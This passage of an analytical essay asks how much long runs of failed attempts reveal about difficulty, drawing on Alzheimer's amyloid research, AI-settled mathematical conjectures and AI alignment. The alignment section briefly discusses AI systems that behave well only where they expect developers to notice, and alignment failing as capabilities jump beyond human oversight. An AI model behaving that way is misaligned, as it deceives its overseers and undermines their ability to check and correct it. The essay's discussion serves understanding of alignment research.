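For five more attempts, t is 1/3 and the formula predicts 0.78 new families. For fifteen more, t is 1 and the prediction is 3 − 2 − 1 = 0, which makes no sense if the first five would already bring 0.78. The formula is right on average over many samples, but it can give inconsistent predictions from a single small sample.

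Even an accurate estimate describes only what researchers tend to try, not which methods exist, because it assumes that the next attempt comes from the same source as the earlier ones. It would be zero if all fifteen attempts had used one method, or if they had covered every possible idea several times. It would also have been zero for the matrix records between 1986 and early 2026, but the new family came from an AI system, a different source of attempts.

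If monoculture is the cause, insiders should rarely produce new families, while people or systems with other habits should produce them more often. If the problem is hard, newcomers should mostly rediscover families that have already failed. A low estimate is reasonable evidence for hardness only if the attempts came from people with varied training and covered many families. Fifteen attempts split 3, 3, 3, 2, 2 and 2 across six families give an estimate of zero, as do fifteen attempts with one method, but the first set is much better evidence that ideas are running out.

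### Alzheimer's disease and the amyloid hypothesis

Research on Alzheimer's disease has had a long run of failures, and researchers disagree about why. According to the amyloid hypothesis, the disease starts when a protein fragment, amyloid-β, accumulates in the brain. If this is true, drugs that remove the fragment or stop the body from making it might slow the disease. Critics say the field spent decades on this one idea while neglecting others.

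How much Alzheimer's drug research looks like a monoculture depends on how we count. Guth (2026), in *The highest clinical trial failure rate for any disease in modern medicine*, sorted 497 mid- and late-stage trials from 2010 to 2026 by how the drug was meant to work. Amyloid was the largest class, with 153 trials, but made up only 31% of the total. By contrast, eleven of the twelve trials that Guth lists as the largest targeted amyloid, and ten of the twelve stopped because the drug was not working. However, the list's heading describes the trials as terminated, and the list leaves out two trials of the diabetes drug semaglutide, which had 3,808 participants between them. Both the share of amyloid trials and the failure rate on the list therefore partly reflect how Guth chose it. *The Clinical Trials Landscape for Alzheimer's Disease* also finds that amyloid drugs are the largest class,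 and that the share of trials with some other targets is growing.

Of 244 Alzheimer's compounds that companies and universities tested between 2002 and 2012, one won approval, a failure rate of 99.6%. *Redirecting Alzheimer's disease therapeutics* identifies the exception as memantine, which treats symptoms but does not stop the disease. This failure rate has the same weakness as a flattening curve, because we would expect it whether the target is wrong or the disease is hard.

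A third reading is that the target was right but the treatments were too weak or came too late. The table shows what we should expect under each reading.

| Observation | Wrong target | Right target, treatment too weak or late | Hard disease, whatever the target |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early amyloid drugs fail | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Drugs that clear amyloid slow the disease | No | Yes, if patients get them early enough | A little at most |
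| Drugs with other targets work | Some should | Uncertain | Rarely |
| Clearing amyloid before symptoms delays the disease | No | Yes | A little at most |

The early trials could not distinguish between the three readings. In *A Critique of the Drug Discovery and Phase 3 Clinical Programs*, Karran and Hardy (2014) counted six amyloid programmes that had recently finished late-stage testing, none of which met its main goals. In *Interpreting Alzheimer’s disease clinical trials in light of the effects on amyloid-β*, Toyn and Ahlijanian (2014) argued that a drug would need to lower amyloid by at least 25% to make a difference, and concluded that by this standard the failed drugs had not tested the hypothesis. Toyn and Ahlijanian both worked for a drug company, but their argument implied a risky prediction that stronger drugs should help.

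Genetic evidence made amyloid a more credible target. Haass and Selkoe (2022) point out in *If amyloid drives Alzheimer disease* that people with Down syndrome have an extra copy of the gene for amyloid's precursor protein and develop Alzheimer's early. In rare cases where the duplicated part of the chromosome lacks this gene, they do not. A mutation found in Iceland lowers amyloid production by about 40% throughout life and protects against the disease. These findings are good evidence that amyloid can start the disease, but much weaker evidence that removing it from a patient who already has symptoms will help.

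#### The antibody results

Two antibodies that clear much more amyloid, lecanemab and donanemab, later slowed patients' decline in large trials. Dewachter, Höglinger and colleagues (2025), in *A peek into the pipeline*, call these the first effects on the course of the disease itself. But in April 2026, a Cochrane review of 17 trials with 20,342 participants, *Are medicines (anti-amyloid monoclonal antibodies) that reduce the build-up of abnormal proteins*, judged the effect of such antibodies on thinking and dementia severity "trivial" after 18 months. HealthDay reports that the difference on one scale of dementia severity was 0.12 standard deviations. The review recommends that future research turn to other mechanisms.

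Hoffman reports in *Cochrane finds Alzheimer's drugs ineffective, as experts slam the review* that many specialists objected to the review's method. Applied Clinical Trials (2026) notes that 15 of the 17 trials were of drugs that had failed or been withdrawn. If the family is all antibodies against amyloid, the average effect is close to zero, which fits the "wrong target" and "hard disease" readings. If it is only the antibodies that clear most of the amyloid, the two that worked best should be counted separately, and their results better fit the "too weak or late" reading.

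People also disagree about how large an effect would matter. Guth doubts the value of lecanemab's benefit and cites a finding that, in mild dementia, even a drug that completely stopped the decline would miss the published threshold for a meaningful difference on a common scale. So the fact that lecanemab missed the threshold is nearly useless as evidence about whether its target was wrong.

In 2018, *Questions concerning the role of amyloid-β in the definition, aetiology and diagnosis* set out how to interpret future trials. A benefit would suggest that amyloid plays some part in the disease but would not prove that its part is central, and one of so many trials might succeed by chance. Continued failure would suggest that the hypothesis was at least partly wrong. A small benefit falls between these outcomes and mainly counts against the simplest version of the hypothesis. Nintil's *The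 failure of monoclonal antibody therapy for Alzheimer's Disease* similarly concludes that the trials are strong evidence against the idea that removing amyloid will stop the disease at any stage.

#### Fresh families in Alzheimer's research

The best test of the monoculture explanation came when companies tried other targets on a large scale. Guth describes four new mechanisms that failed between 2022 and 2026. Semaglutide improved some biological markers but not thinking. Simufilam, which targets a protein called filamin A, failed on both main measures in a trial of 1,125 people. An antibody designed to activate the brain's immune cells reached its target but brought no benefit, and a company stopped a trial of a drug that raises levels of the protein progranulin. If we use 0.2 and 0.02 again, the four failures favour hardness over monoculture by 2.3 to 1.

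Guth blames institutions for the years spent on amyloid. Grant panels favoured the dominant theory, regulators accepted amyloid clearance as grounds for approval, and companies did not want to abandon expensive programmes. These pressures may well have narrowed the search, but the later failures suggest that a broader search would not have found a treatment quickly.

Although the four mechanisms differ, their trials may still share the flaw of treating people too late. Changes in the brain begin 15 to 25 years before symptoms, while nearly all of the trials treated people who already had symptoms. Suppose there is an even chance that late treatment defeats every drug. Suppose also that, if it doesn't, each new mechanism has a 0.4 chance of working under monoculture and a 0.04 chance under hardness, which keeps the overall chances the same. The four failures then favour hardness by only 1.6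 to 1.

Trials in people without symptoms could test this. In 2025 researchers reported signs that an antibody that had failed in patients with symptoms might delay dementia in people with inherited Alzheimer's who received it earlier. The evidence is preliminary, partly because everyone in that phase of the study knew they were receiving the drug.

### Objections to counting fresh failures

People often decide which attempts count as a family after they know the results. Someone who believes the problem is hard can split one failed family into five and count five failures, while someone who blames the method can merge five families into one. Five failed families favour hardness by 2.8 to 1 if they are independent, but by only 1.2 to 1 if they succeed or fail together. Good-Turing estimates also depend on the grouping. In the example with fifteen attempts, splitting one family of two attempts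 into separate families raises the estimate from 0.2 to 0.33.

The best protection is to decide what counts as the same method before the results come in, and a proved barrier is an unusually good way to do this. The polynomial method for matrices reached 2.25, which the 2014 limit had ruled out for the standard laser method, so the two methods must differ in at least one way that matters, even though they share some ideas.

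Another objection is that researchers may have neglected a family because it was worse. Dennis Selkoe argues, for example, that the Alzheimer's field converged on amyloid because the evidence for it was strong. If neglected families have only a quarter of the usual chance of success (0.05 under monoculture and 0.005 under hardness), five failures favour hardness by only 1.3 to 1. The reason for the neglect therefore matters. If it was regulation or funding, the family's chance of success may be as good as the usual method's, but if specialists had examined the family and found serious flaws, its failure was predictable.

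New families of methods also tend to get less effort than the old one, which may have had decades of refinement before a new family gets one small grant. With a tenth of the effort needed for a serious attempt, a new family has about a 0.022 chance of success under monoculture and 0.002 under hardness. Five failures then favour hardness by only 1.1 to 1, and it takes fifty to provide as much evidence as five failed serious attempts. This objection partly applies to Alzheimer's research, where most new mechanisms had only one or two large trials in which to find the right dose and patients, though the trials were not small.

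| Five fresh families | Failure of all five favours hardness by | One success favours monoculture by |
|---|---|---|
| Serious and independent attempts | 2.8 to 1 | 10 to 1 |
| All succeed or fail together | 1.2 to 1 | 10 to 1 |
| A quarter of the usual chance | 1.3 to 1 | 10 to 1 |
| A tenth of the usual effort | 1.1 to 1 | 11 to 1 |

All three objections make failures less informative, but a success remains almost as informative as before. A weak or underfunded newcomer is unlikely to succeed under either explanation, but its success is still about ten times as likely if the old method was the obstacle. That ratio holds only if the disadvantage lowers both chances in the same proportion. If neglected families had a 0.05 chance under monoculture and still had 0.02 under hardness, a success would favour monoculture by only 2.5 to 1.

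## Open mathematical problems as a test

Mathematicians usually know who posed a conjecture and when someone settled it, so we can check afterwards whether a long run of failures meant the problem was hard. For most of history this was a weak check, because the people who succeeded had much the same training as those who had failed. In 2025 and 2026, AI systems began to settle open problems too, sometimes by routes that mathematicians had overlooked.

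### How long conjectures stay open

The research group AI Impacts collected conjectures from Wikipedia in 2014 and checked their status again in 2020. Bergal, in *Resolutions of mathematical conjectures over time*, reports that the share still open falls almost exponentially with age, with a half-life of 117 years. About half are still open after 117 years, and about a quarter after 234 years.

Bergal warns that the list is a biased sample. People may be more likely to remember an old conjecture if someone solved it, which would make the half-life look too short. Conjectures that were solved within a few years may never have become famous, and leaving them out would make the half-life look too long.

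*On the distribution of time-to-proof of mathematical conjectures* (Hisano and Sornette, 2012) used a similar list of 144 conjectures, of which mathematicians had settled 60 by January 2012. Hisano and Sornette could not reject the simplest model, in which every open conjecture has the same 0.01 chance of being settled each year, for an average wait of 100 years. But they had little confidence in it. The number of new conjectures had grown by about 2% a year, roughly as fast as the world's population, and the list seemed to lack many conjectures that people had settled within a few decades. Three other distributions fitted the data about as well.

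The choice among the three models matters for old problems. One model, a lognormal curve with a median of 67 years, gives a conjecture a 1.2% chance of being resolved in a given year when it is 30 years old, 0.85% at 100 years and 0.48% at 300. A constant rate gives 1% at every age. The records are too sparse to show which model is right.

### What a constant rate implies

A constant rate of solution gives the fixed-chance model from the running example, with years in place of attempts. Among conjectures that people can settle, a 300-year-old one is as likely to be settled in the next decade as a new one. But the longer a conjecture stays open, the less likely it is that people can settle it at all. If the credence that they can starts at 0.8 and the rate is 0.01 a year, a century of failure lowers the credence to 0.60, and two centuries lower it to 0.35.

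It is easy to go wrong when applying such a rate to a problem that is already old. In 2010 an article in New Scientist used 18 solved problems to put the chance of settling P versus NP by 2024 at about 50%. Hisano and Sornette lowered this to 41%, which is what a rate of 0.01 gives for the whole 53 years from 1971, when Stephen Cook posed the problem. But by 2012 people had already failed for 41 of those years. For the remaining twelve, the same rate gives 11%. (Hisano and Sornette also mention growth in the number of mathematicians, which would raise both figures.)

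The apparently constant rate is surprising because conjectures surely differ in difficulty, and the easy ones should be solved first, leaving a harder remainder. One possible explanation is that effort grew over time and offset the increasing difficulty. If the effort on each conjecture grew by 2% a year, the share of conjectures still open would fall roughly as the total effort to the power −0.01/0.02, or −0.5. This is Cotton-Barratt's Pareto prior with α = 0.5, which gives each doubling of effort a 29% chance of success. However, the number of conjectures grew about as fast as the population, so the effort on each one may hardly have grown. In that case, a constant rate per year is also a constant rate per unit of effort, and growing effort doesn't explain it.

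Whatever the explanation, the old rate did not last. If 84 open conjectures were each settled at a rate of 0.01 a year, one would be settled about every 14 months. Liu (2026), in *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research*, lists the problems that AI systems, often working with mathematicians, have settled since 2025. The results from July to November 2026 alone include a disproof of the Jacobian conjecture in three or more dimensions and proofs of the Unique Games Conjecture, VP ≠ VNP and the Riemann hypothesis. The historical rate depended on who was searching and how, as well as on the problems.

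### Erdős problem 1196

A set of whole numbers is *primitive* if no member divides another. The primes are an example, and so are the whole numbers from 101 to 200. Erdős measured such a set by adding up 1/(a log a) over its members a, where log is the natural logarithm. The sum for the primes is about 1.6366, and Jared Lichtman proved in 2022 that no primitive set has a larger sum (leaving aside the set that contains only 1).

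In 1966 Erdős, András Sárközy and Endre Szemerédi conjectured that if every member of such a set is at least x, the sum is at most 1 plus an amount that shrinks to zero as x grows. This is problem 1196 in the Erdős database. Lichtman also lowered the upper bound here, to 1.399, but then got stuck.

In April 2026 Liam Price, a 23-year-old with no advanced training in mathematics, gave the problem to OpenAI's GPT-5.4 Pro in a single prompt. According to Scientific American's *An amateur just solved a 60-year-old math problem*, Price didn't know the problem's history and was trying Erdős problems as a pastime. The model's proof was poorly written, but it worked. Tao, who helped Lichtman shorten it, said that everyone who had worked on the problem had begun with the same standard sequence of moves and "collectively made a slight wrong turn at move one". He thought the problem was probably easier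 than people had expected.

#### The old route and the new one

*Primitive sets and von Mangoldt chains* (Alexeev, Barreto and colleagues, 2026) lets us see where the two approaches differ. Both use chains of numbers in which each number divides the one before. A primitive set can contain at most one number from any such chain, so we can limit the size of the set by choosing the chains well.

Much of the earlier work, starting with a 1935 paper by Erdős, implicitly used one chain for each number, formed by repeatedly removing the largest prime factor, so 12 leads to 4, then 2, then 1. In the new method, the chain is random. Each step divides the current number n by one of its divisors that is a prime p or a power of p, and each such divisor has probability log p / log n. From 12, the chain goes to 6 or to 3 with probability 0.28 each, and to 4 with probability 0.44. These probabilities always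 sum to 1 because the logarithms of a number's prime factors, counted with repetition, add up to the logarithm of the number. Number theorists have long known this identity, but nobody had applied it to primitive sets in this way.

We can picture the proof as water running downhill, with an amount 1/(n log n) passing through every number n and running down to smaller numbers in the proportions above. For large n, almost exactly as much water arrives as leaves. The total flow from numbers of at least x to numbers below x is about 1. No drop passes through two members of a primitive set, since one would then have to divide the other. The amounts passing through the members therefore add up to at most about 1, and this is the sum Erdős wanted to bound.

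The old chains alone could not have given this result. An argument that used only those chains would also apply to a wider class of sets, for which Lichtman had already shown that the conjecture fails by a factor of about 1.78. His bound of 1.399 is that factor multiplied by π/4, so he had partly overcome this limit with other ideas. Alexeev and colleagues note in a footnote that, in retrospect, this helps explain why abandoning the old chains is useful.

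#### The family formula applied

Nobody has counted the failed attempts on problem 1196, but if they all began the same way, the family formula needs only a rough count. With the values from the running example, the credence that people could settle the problem is 0.67 after either ten failures or a thousand. Someone who had noticed the trouble with the old chains might have put the chance that this family was workable at 0.1 instead of 0.5, and then no number of failures could have lowered the credence below 0.78.

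The formula also gives the first attempt in a new family, such as Price's single prompt, a 13% chance of success, which is high for a problem that had been open for 60 years.

The old starting point had also held back work on related problems. Alexeev and colleagues used the new method to prove another conjecture from 1966 (problem 1217), a corrected version of a conjecture by William Banks and Greg Martin, and a claim about the prime 2 that Lichtman had left open. One habit may explain why most of these problems were stuck, in which case they were not separate signs that the whole area was hard. The new method did not solve problem 143, which asks a similar question about sets of real numbers.

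### Sweeps over hundreds of problems

Problem 1196 became famous because its solution was surprising, so we can't use it to estimate how often a long record of failure is misleading. For that we need to know how many problems AI systems tried and failed to solve, which several sweeps have counted.

| Sweep | Problems attempted | Settled | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google DeepMind's Aletheia, Erdős problems | 700 | 4 | 0.6% |
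| Formal proof search, Erdős statements | 353 | 9 | 2.5% |
| FrontierMath Erdős, GPT-6 Astra, one attempt each | 68 | 2 | 3% |
| FrontierMath Erdős, GPT-6 Astra, all attempts | 68 | 5 | 7% |
| OpenAI's release of October 2026 | About 4,000 | 372 groups of results | About 9% |

Feng and colleagues ran the Aletheia system on the Erdős database. Aletheia's row includes only the four problems that Liu lists as solved autonomously, not those with solutions already in the literature. The nine statements in the second row come from seven problems, because the list included parts and variants. Adamczewski and Bloom consider four of the seven unambiguously resolved. The last row is based on the assumption that each group of results settles one problem. Liu reports that about half of OpenAI's manuscripts were unverified at release, and that within days the company withdrew three and revised fourteen.

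The rising shares in the table do not show that later sweeps chose easier problems, since the models had also improved. We also cannot tell from the table whether people had seriously attempted the problems. According to *Lectures on AI for Mathematics* (2026), many of the 700 stayed open because the relevant literature was scattered or the wording was ambiguous. One of the problems AI systems "solved" in January 2026 turned out to be an exercise from China's selection test for the 2012 International Mathematical Olympiad.

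Thomas Bloom, who runs the Erdős database, sorts the solved problems into two groups. Many were obscure and needed only small changes to well-known techniques. These had hardly any earlier failed attempts to use as a test. Three others (problems 90, 146 and 183) were famous and had already led to many papers and partial results. Mathematicians had probably also spent serious effort on problem 1196 and the five from the FrontierMath benchmark, bringing the total to about nine settled Erdős problems. Most of the benchmark's problems have received a great deal of attention over several decades.

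The five from the benchmark are the cleanest evidence, because Bloom chose the list in advance for difficulty and interest. GPT-6 Astra settled problem 74 in all six of its attempts, which cost between $47 and $271 each, and Adamczewski and Bloom's first impression is that the six solutions contain three distinct arguments. It also settled problem 126 in all four attempts. Yet all 172 attempts on 56 other problems failed. Across the problems the model tried repeatedly, about 7% of attempts succeeded. If every attempt had an independent 7% chance, the probability of all 172 failing would be a few in a million. As with the repeated samples on benchmarks, a model's attempts on one problem mostly succeed together or fail together.

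The failures are only weak evidence about whether any one of the 56 problems is solvable. Suppose 80% of the 68 problems are solvable. In that case, GPT-6 Astra settled about 9% of the solvable ones and failed on the other 91%, so its failure on a given problem should lower the probability that the problem is solvable only from 0.80 to 0.78.

### The proofs of autumn 2026

The famous results of autumn 2026 are better tests than most Erdős problems in one respect, because the problems were clearly not neglected. It is harder to judge whether the proofs used new methods, because they are long and mathematicians have only begun to understand them.

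#### The Unique Games Conjecture

Subhash Khot's Unique Games Conjecture implies that, for many optimisation problems, it is extremely hard to find an approximate answer even slightly better than the one a standard technique gives. OpenAI released a proof of the conjecture on 6 October 2026. Proofs in this area often depend on a code, a redundant way of writing down an answer so that a few random checks will reveal errors. *The Mathocalypse* (Aaronson, 2026) quotes the first reactions of Dana Moshkovitz, a complexity theorist who had worked towards a proof for many years. Moshkovitz described a "completely new bizarre code" with a recursive construction, unlike the long code and short code that specialists knew.

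This looks like a new method family, although Moshkovitz still suspected that a more natural code would also work. But the older methods had not been exhausted. Quanta Magazine's *As AI Closed In on ‘Unique Games’ Proof* (2026) reports that three computer scientists rushed to publish a milestone result of their own after hearing rumours of an AI proof. If shared methods alone explained the earlier failures, such progress from people in the field should have been rare.

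Many of Moshkovitz's colleagues had doubted that the conjecture was true. If long failure contributed to their doubts, it misled them here.

#### VP ≠ VNP

Anthropic and OpenAI each released a proof that VP ≠ VNP on the same day in November. Both proofs show that computing a quantity called the permanent takes more than polynomially many additions and multiplications. At first impression, Aaronson (2026) finds the two similar in *I’ve been drinking wine in my kitchen*. Each begins with an elaborate compression step and ends with diagonalization, which Aaronson calls the oldest trick in the book. Diagonalization constructs something that differs from every item on a list.

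The final technique was therefore familiar, but people had lacked a way to put the problem into a form where it would work. Neither proof used Geometric Complexity Theory, a research programme that had directly targeted a closely related question. Failures within that programme were weaker evidence of difficulty than they might seem, given the programme's ambition.

The two companies' models may have found the same approach because it was the natural one, or because they share tendencies, as models from different companies often seem to on benchmarks.

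#### The Riemann hypothesis

The Riemann hypothesis, proposed in 1859, says that all the important zeros of a certain function lie on one line. If true, it would give mathematicians precise bounds on how the primes are distributed. If someone began with a credence of 0.8 that people could settle it, and assumed a constant 0.01 chance of success each year if they could, 167 years of failure would have lowered that credence to 0.43.

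In August 2026 Scientific American reported that Anthropic's Claude had tried 650 ideas that didn't work, while 60 subordinate agents vetted its approaches. Claude raised the proven minimum share of zeros on the critical line to 67.2%, which Anthropic describes as an unintended by-product of a request to resolve the Riemann hypothesis. The mathematician James Maynard saw "no pathway" from these approaches to the hypothesis, since even a share of 100% would allow rare exceptions.

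Three months later, the Anthropic mathematician Levent Alpöge, working with Claude, had a complete proof. If each of the 650 ideas had been an independent attempt with a 1% chance of success, their failure would have lowered a credence of 0.8 to 0.006. Maynard's judgement was sound for those approaches, but extending it to the problem would have been a mistake. The successful proof started instead from an argument that Sergei Stepanov had used for a related statement with polynomials in place of whole numbers.

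Another partial result was a better sign that the problem was solvable. Aaronson (2026) recalls in *The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis* that, before the full proof, AI had shown that the zeros are at most 3/8 away from the line. Mathematicians had never improved on the elementary limit of 1/2. Reducing this limit to zero would prove the hypothesis, unlike raising the proportion of zeros known to lie on the line.

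Experts had expected to need new mathematics. *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (Williams, 2026) quotes Tao as saying in March that the solution would need either a new type of mathematics or a new connection between existing areas. Tao later guessed that an AI-assisted proof might come in 2050. In *An Atlas of the Riemann Proof*, Zador writes that, as far as mathematicians can yet tell, no new kind of mathematics was necessary. Zador analyzed the proof's files automatically and found steps in 12 of 35 fields, more than in any of four other computer-checked proofs. Of the links between steps, 29% join different fields. These figures are rough because Zador is not a mathematician and sorted the files by their names.

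If they are roughly right, the proof combined known tools from an unusually wide range of fields. It also took about 17 million lines of Lean, though later versions will probably be much shorter. Earlier failures were therefore better evidence of difficulty here than on problem 1196, where one different step made a short proof possible. But the problem was hard partly because mathematicians specialise, and few could have searched across a dozen fields. Williams also reports that Alessandro Maria Masullo has written a draft proof of about 900 pages without AI. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, cautions that Masullo himself describes it as still far from ready. If Masullo can complete it, the hypothesis was also within reach of human methods.

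### Failure to prove something false

On several famous problems, people had failed because the statement they were trying to prove was false. Erdős conjectured that n points in the plane can have only slightly more than n pairs at distance exactly 1. In May 2026, an OpenAI model disproved this with a construction from algebraic number theory. In July, an explicit counterexample disproved the Jacobian conjecture, which concerns when polynomial maps can be reversed. GPT-6 Astra settled five problems in the FrontierMath benchmark, two of them by disproof. One of those two, Erdős problem 1, dates from 1931 and was probably the oldest Erdős problem still open.

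The value of the failures as evidence depends on the goal, as it did for squaring the circle. Each failed proof of the Jacobian conjecture was weak but correct evidence that no proof existed. It was a mistake to take the same failures as evidence that nobody could settle the question either way. When failed attempts make a proof less likely, some of the probability they remove should go to the statement being false, rather than all of it to the problem being too hard. People who count only attempts at a proof may overlook how few people have searched for a counterexample.

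Experts on matrix multiplication learned too little from failure. Aaronson (2026), in *HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT*, recalls colleagues who were extremely confident that the best exponent was 2, although decades of work had never brought it near that value. The best exponent turned out to be 2.25. Although the failures had wrongly suggested a limit near 2.37, they were still a fair reason to doubt that the exponent would ever reach 2.

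### New methods or stronger solvers

When an AI solves an old problem, it may be because people had all used the wrong method, or because the AI was more capable than they were. If people had all used the wrong method, their failures should have been given little weight. If the AI was more capable, the problem was too hard for the people who tried it, and their failures were good evidence of that.

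The FrontierMath benchmark keeps many of the conditions in this comparison the same, and only the newest of its five AI systems solved any problems. This suggests that model strength mattered most, although a stronger model may also produce more kinds of method. Problem 1196 suggests otherwise, because GPT-5.4 Pro solved it from a single prompt, while the later GPT-5.5 solved none of the benchmark's 68 problems. If a comparatively weak model could solve 1196 so quickly, people probably found it difficult because of where they started.

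Liu describes cases in which the model stayed much the same but the organisation of the search changed. GPT-5.5 Pro alone did not solve a combinatorics problem, but Danus, a system in which several GPT-5.5 agents share verified facts, solved it in about five days. GPT-6 Astra failed to find a new proof of a result called the Hartshorne conjecture, even with guidance from an expert. A system related to Danus and built on GPT-6 Astra found one in 20 hours without such guidance. Liu worked on these systems and selected the cases, and the longer runs also used more effort. Still, the cases are a reason not to judge a problem's difficulty, or even a model's ability, by the model's failure in one set-up.

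Some of the apparently new methods may also have come from people. After OpenAI announced ten results in August 2026, researchers in the field said key ideas might have come from their own unpublished work. If so, some of the people who were thought to be stuck already knew a method that looked new to outsiders.

A publicized success is still good evidence about the problem it solved, but a collection of them can't show how often long failure is misleading, because failed attempts get less publicity. Suppose only one long-open problem in a hundred has an easy route that people overlooked. A search of 4,000 long-open problems could still produce 40 stories like that of problem 1196. Someone who read only those stories might conclude that most long-open problems are easy.

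A sweep of open problems that reports how many it attempted gives at least a lower limit on the share that were solvable despite past failures. GPT-6 Astra settled five of 68 problems that Bloom had picked for their apparent difficulty, in most cases for a few hundred dollars. For about 7% of the problems, then, decades of failure were a poor guide to what a capable solver could do. The true share may be much higher, because the model may have failed on other problems for reasons unrelated to their difficulty. A better test would give one system two sets of problems of the same age, one that mathematicians had worked on heavily and one that they had ignored. If failed attempts predict difficulty, the system should solve a larger share of the neglected problems.

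Some problems remain open even after attempts by the new solvers. By the latest reports, these include the Jacobian conjecture in two dimensions (the case experts care about most) and P versus NP, which was still open on 25 November 2026. One specialist, Aaronson, has published his credence that P and NP are different. It fell from 97% to 95% when AI systems refuted a related hypothesis, then rose to 96% after the proof of VP ≠ VNP.

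Those figures are about whether the statement is true. Aaronson's view of whether anyone will soon prove it changed much more. He wrote on 25 November that he felt "for the first time ever" that a proof was not far off. Fortnow, who had the same news, saw no good approach to the problem. Aaronson's expectation rests mainly on how many other problems the new solvers had settled, while Fortnow was judging the methods that people know. Fifty-five years of human failure count for less if the next attempt comes from a different kind of solver, but so far nobody has published a method by which that solver would get past the known barriers.

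## What failed attempts say about AI alignment

AI alignment is the task of making AI systems reliably pursue what their developers and users intend. Nobody has shown how to do this for systems much more capable than people, and researchers disagree about what follows from that. Transformer's *No, alignment isn’t solved* (2026) describes two researchers who have become far more optimistic. Adrià Garriga-Alonso left a job in AI safety because he saw "no point" in more speculative alignment work. David Dalrymple, of the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency, lowered his estimate of the chance that AI will cause human extinction from 40–50% to 5–8%, even if alignment research makes no further progress. Other researchers think the hardest part of the problem is still untouched.

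### How anyone would recognise a solution

A proof checker can confirm that someone has settled a conjecture, but alignment has no equivalent. Researchers can test only the systems they have, in the situations they think of. A system that passes every test may have the goals its developers intended, or it may behave well only where it predicts they would notice bad behavior. Jan Leike, who leads Anthropic's Alignment Science team, told the publication Transformer that the field is still doing alignment "on easy mode" because models aren't really superhuman yet.

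People sometimes overlooked existing solutions to Erdős problems, but in alignment the greater danger is believing a method works when it doesn't. Suppose a new method has a 0.1 chance of working on systems more capable than people. It passes a test on today's models with probability 0.95 if it would work on those systems, and 0.4 if it wouldn't. One pass raises the chance that the method works from 0.10 to 0.21, and ten independent passes would raise it above 0.99. But successes can depend on one another just as failures can. If a method passes one test because people can judge the system's answers, and every other test also relies on people being able to do so, the method will probably pass them all, and ten passes are little more evidence than one.

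Researchers also disagree about how safe a system must be for an attempt to count as a success. Stuart Russell, a professor of AI, says that companies would have to make their systems "millions of times safer" to match the risks people accept from nuclear reactors. He might therefore count a method that halves the rate of bad behaviour as a failure, even if a company counts it as a success.

### What people make of the record

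A common argument for patience is that the field is young and small, so we should expect slow progress. This implies a prior that puts much of the probability on alignment needing far more work than anyone has done. *If AI alignment is only as hard as building the steam engine*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, discusses a chart of such a prior by the researcher Chris Olah, which runs from "trivial" through the steam engine, the Apollo programme and P versus NP to "impossible".

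We can turn such a scale into a log-uniform prior. Suppose, for illustration, that a solvable alignment problem is equally likely to need 1,000 to 10,000 person-years of work, 10,000 to 100,000, and so on up to 10 million, and that researchers have spent 10,000 so far. They have covered one of the four ranges, so if the problem is solvable, the probability that they would have failed so far is 0.75. A credence of 0.80 that the problem is solvable therefore falls only to 0.75. Whether the attempts had much in common hardly matters, because nobody with this prior would have expected success yet. P versus NP fits badly on a scale of effort, though. If alignment resembles it, researchers probably lack an idea, and more person-years will help only if they bring new ideas.

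#### A shared omission

Nate Soares, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, expects AI systems to reach a point where their abilities suddenly extend to many new domains while their alignment does not, which he calls the "sharp left turn". In 2022 he reviewed a long list of alignment plans and argued that few of them address how to keep a system pointed at any goal through this turn. The plans included training AI systems to be truthful, training one system to report what another has learned, and dividing the work among narrow AI services. According to Soares, these plans either assume that the turn will not happen or try to avoid the problem.

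In the family formula's terms, most of the field's plans depend on one assumption, and if it is false, they all fail. Their failure would then provide almost no evidence about whether alignment is solvable. Soares accepts this consequence. He considers the problem "normally hard" and is pessimistic because so few people are working on what he sees as its core.

He also writes that a hundred fairly uncorrelated agendas aimed at the core would make him think the odds might be favourable, even if he expected each one to fail. The arithmetic supports him, provided the agendas are nearly uncorrelated. If each had a 1% chance of success, six independent agendas would have a 6% chance of producing at least one success, and a hundred would have a 63% chance. But if all hundred relied on an assumption with an even chance of being true, and each had a 2% chance of success if it was, the chance would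 be only 43%.

The weakness of this reading is that it groups the plans by a disputed forecast. Garriga-Alonso argues that progress has been extremely smooth and that no single new model will gain a decisive advantage. If he is right, the plans may not share a fatal omission. Only people who already expect the turn will find Soares's grouping persuasive, whereas a proved barrier in mathematics puts methods in one family regardless of anyone's forecast. Soares also warns that he may have misunderstood some of the plans.

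#### An untested hard part

Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment stress-testing at Anthropic, writes in *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* (2025) that most current language models are "pretty well aligned". He expects the crucial difficulty to be overseeing systems that are smarter than people, and nobody has such systems to test. On this view, the prior should give good odds for problems that people can see and be very uncertain about those they can't. Many of the methods also depend on the same condition, that people can tell good behaviour from bad. Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research similarly expects "lots of stuff" to break down once models are far beyond human ability.

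Garriga-Alonso disagrees with Hubinger about how much we can learn about later systems from today's evidence. If each model is only a little more capable than the last, developers can fail many times and learn from each failure, as in the version of the running example where the chance of success rises with every attempt. Each new model is then a fresh test, and a long series of good results is strong evidence about later systems. Hubinger's view implies that the good results could end abruptly when human judgement stops being reliable.

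| Reading | Difficulty | Dependence | What the record does to "solvable" |
|---|---|---|---|
| The field is young | May need many times the work done so far | Matters little yet | Lowers it slightly |
| Plans share an omission | Normal, if people work on the core | Nearly all plans fail together | Hardly changes it |
| The hard part is untested | Moderate now, unknown for superhuman systems | Methods share a need for human judgement | Hardly changes it |
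| Developers can learn as they go | Rises gradually with each model | Each model is a fairly separate test | Raises it |

Under each of these readings, past failures are not strong evidence that alignment is unsolvable. The pessimists rely on arguments about future systems and on how little relevant work they see.

A problem can be solvable in principle and still not be solved in time, so the time and resources available matter too. Hubinger expects people to succeed if alignment only requires training away bad behaviour that is easy to detect. The post about the steam engine replies that even then they will fail unless governments and developers take the risk of extinction more seriously. Greenblatt thinks the risk from misalignment depends heavily on how hard people try, and has written that international coordination and large investments in safety could reduce it to 7%.

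### The effort to explain neural networks fully

*Mechanistic interpretability* is the attempt to understand how a neural network works by studying its internal parts. Complete success would make alignment much easier to check, since people could look for bad goals directly instead of inferring them from behaviour. Soares supported this research in 2022, but thought its progress until then was consistent with never reaching its most ambitious targets. The field is a good test case because it has a fairly clear goal, a dominant method and, since 2025, a record of disappointing results.

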